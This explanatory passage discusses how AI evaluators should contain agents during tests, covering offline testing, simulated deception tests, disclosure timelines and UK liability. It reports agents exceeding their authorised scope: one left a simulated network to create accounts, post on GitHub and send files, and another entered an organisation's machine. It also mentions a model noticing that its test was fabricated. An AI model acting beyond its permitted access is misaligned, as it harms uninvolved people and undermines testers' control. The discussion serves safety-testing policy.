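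Testers can keep an agent offline and still provide much of what it legitimately needs by giving it local copies of tools, packages and documentation. In the most serious run at AISI, the agent created accounts, posted on GitHub and sent files. An agent working offline could not reach real people in these ways. The local copies will lack the newest material, which matters if the test is about flaws published that week.

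Testers need a real or simulated person to find out whether a model would deceive a maintainer, and people are harder to simulate realistically. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra with Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole scenario, so none of the agent's actions reached the real world. But in most scenarios the agent recognised that the results were fabricated, which leaves some doubt about how it would treat real people. That uncertainty is still better than testing deception on people who never agreed to take part.

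The most reasonable approach is to test offline by default and allow live access only when a question can't be answered any other way. Anthropic's August rules are much the same. If an outside evaluation of an unreleased model requires the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator must first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that goes outside its scope.

Too much caution would also do harm. If safety problems lead to fewer outside tests, the public learns less about what new models can do. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 was the first model Anthropic had released without sending it to AISI. AISI's riskiest cyber evaluations were on hold then, so the incident may have been part of the reason, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. AISI's standard for resuming those evaluations is sensible, as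 it requires a test environment to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### What do testers owe the people affected?

At a minimum, testers should tell the people affected, remove whatever the agent left behind and publish what happened. AISI and Anthropic both say they contacted the affected parties, and AISI worked with GitHub to clean up the site. Cleaning up requires a complete record of the accounts, files and messages an agent created, so testers should keep one for every run with outside access.

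Most of the delay came from testers not noticing the attacks.

| Incident | When the agent acted | When testers found out | When they told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test | 25 to 28 July 2026 | 28 July | 4 August |
| PyPI package | 18 July 2026 | 24 July | 30 July |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | 9 September |

In the first two cases, the public knew within a week of the discovery. In the third, more than six months passed before Anthropic noticed. During that time, the organisation whose machine the agent had entered may not have known to check for damage or replace its passwords.

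Quick disclosure can also be less accurate. Anthropic says its wish to disclose quickly limited its first search and analysis. Testers could avoid much of the conflict between speed and accuracy by warning victims immediately, publishing the basic facts soon afterwards, and waiting to explain why the model acted as it did until they have tested their explanations with experiments.

The legal position is less clear. *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, says that AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre on the day it found the activity, but does not discuss liability.

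The basic offence in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person who intends to gain access to a computer and knows that the access is unauthorised. For damage to a computer, recklessness about the damage can be enough, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorised. An AI agent is not a person in law, so a prosecutor would have to prove what the testers intended and knew. AISI's staff had asked for an attack on a simulated network and did not know that the agent had gone elsewhere, so a conviction looks unlikely.

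Someone harmed by an agent could instead sue the testers for negligence, which doesn't require intent. The victim would have to show that the testers failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a loss the law recognises. English courts rarely award damages in negligence for lost time or money alone, so Demir and the maintainer would probably get nothing for the hours they spent dealing with the attack. A victim with damaged property would have a better case. Testers who now give an agent open internet access without live monitoring would also struggle to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.
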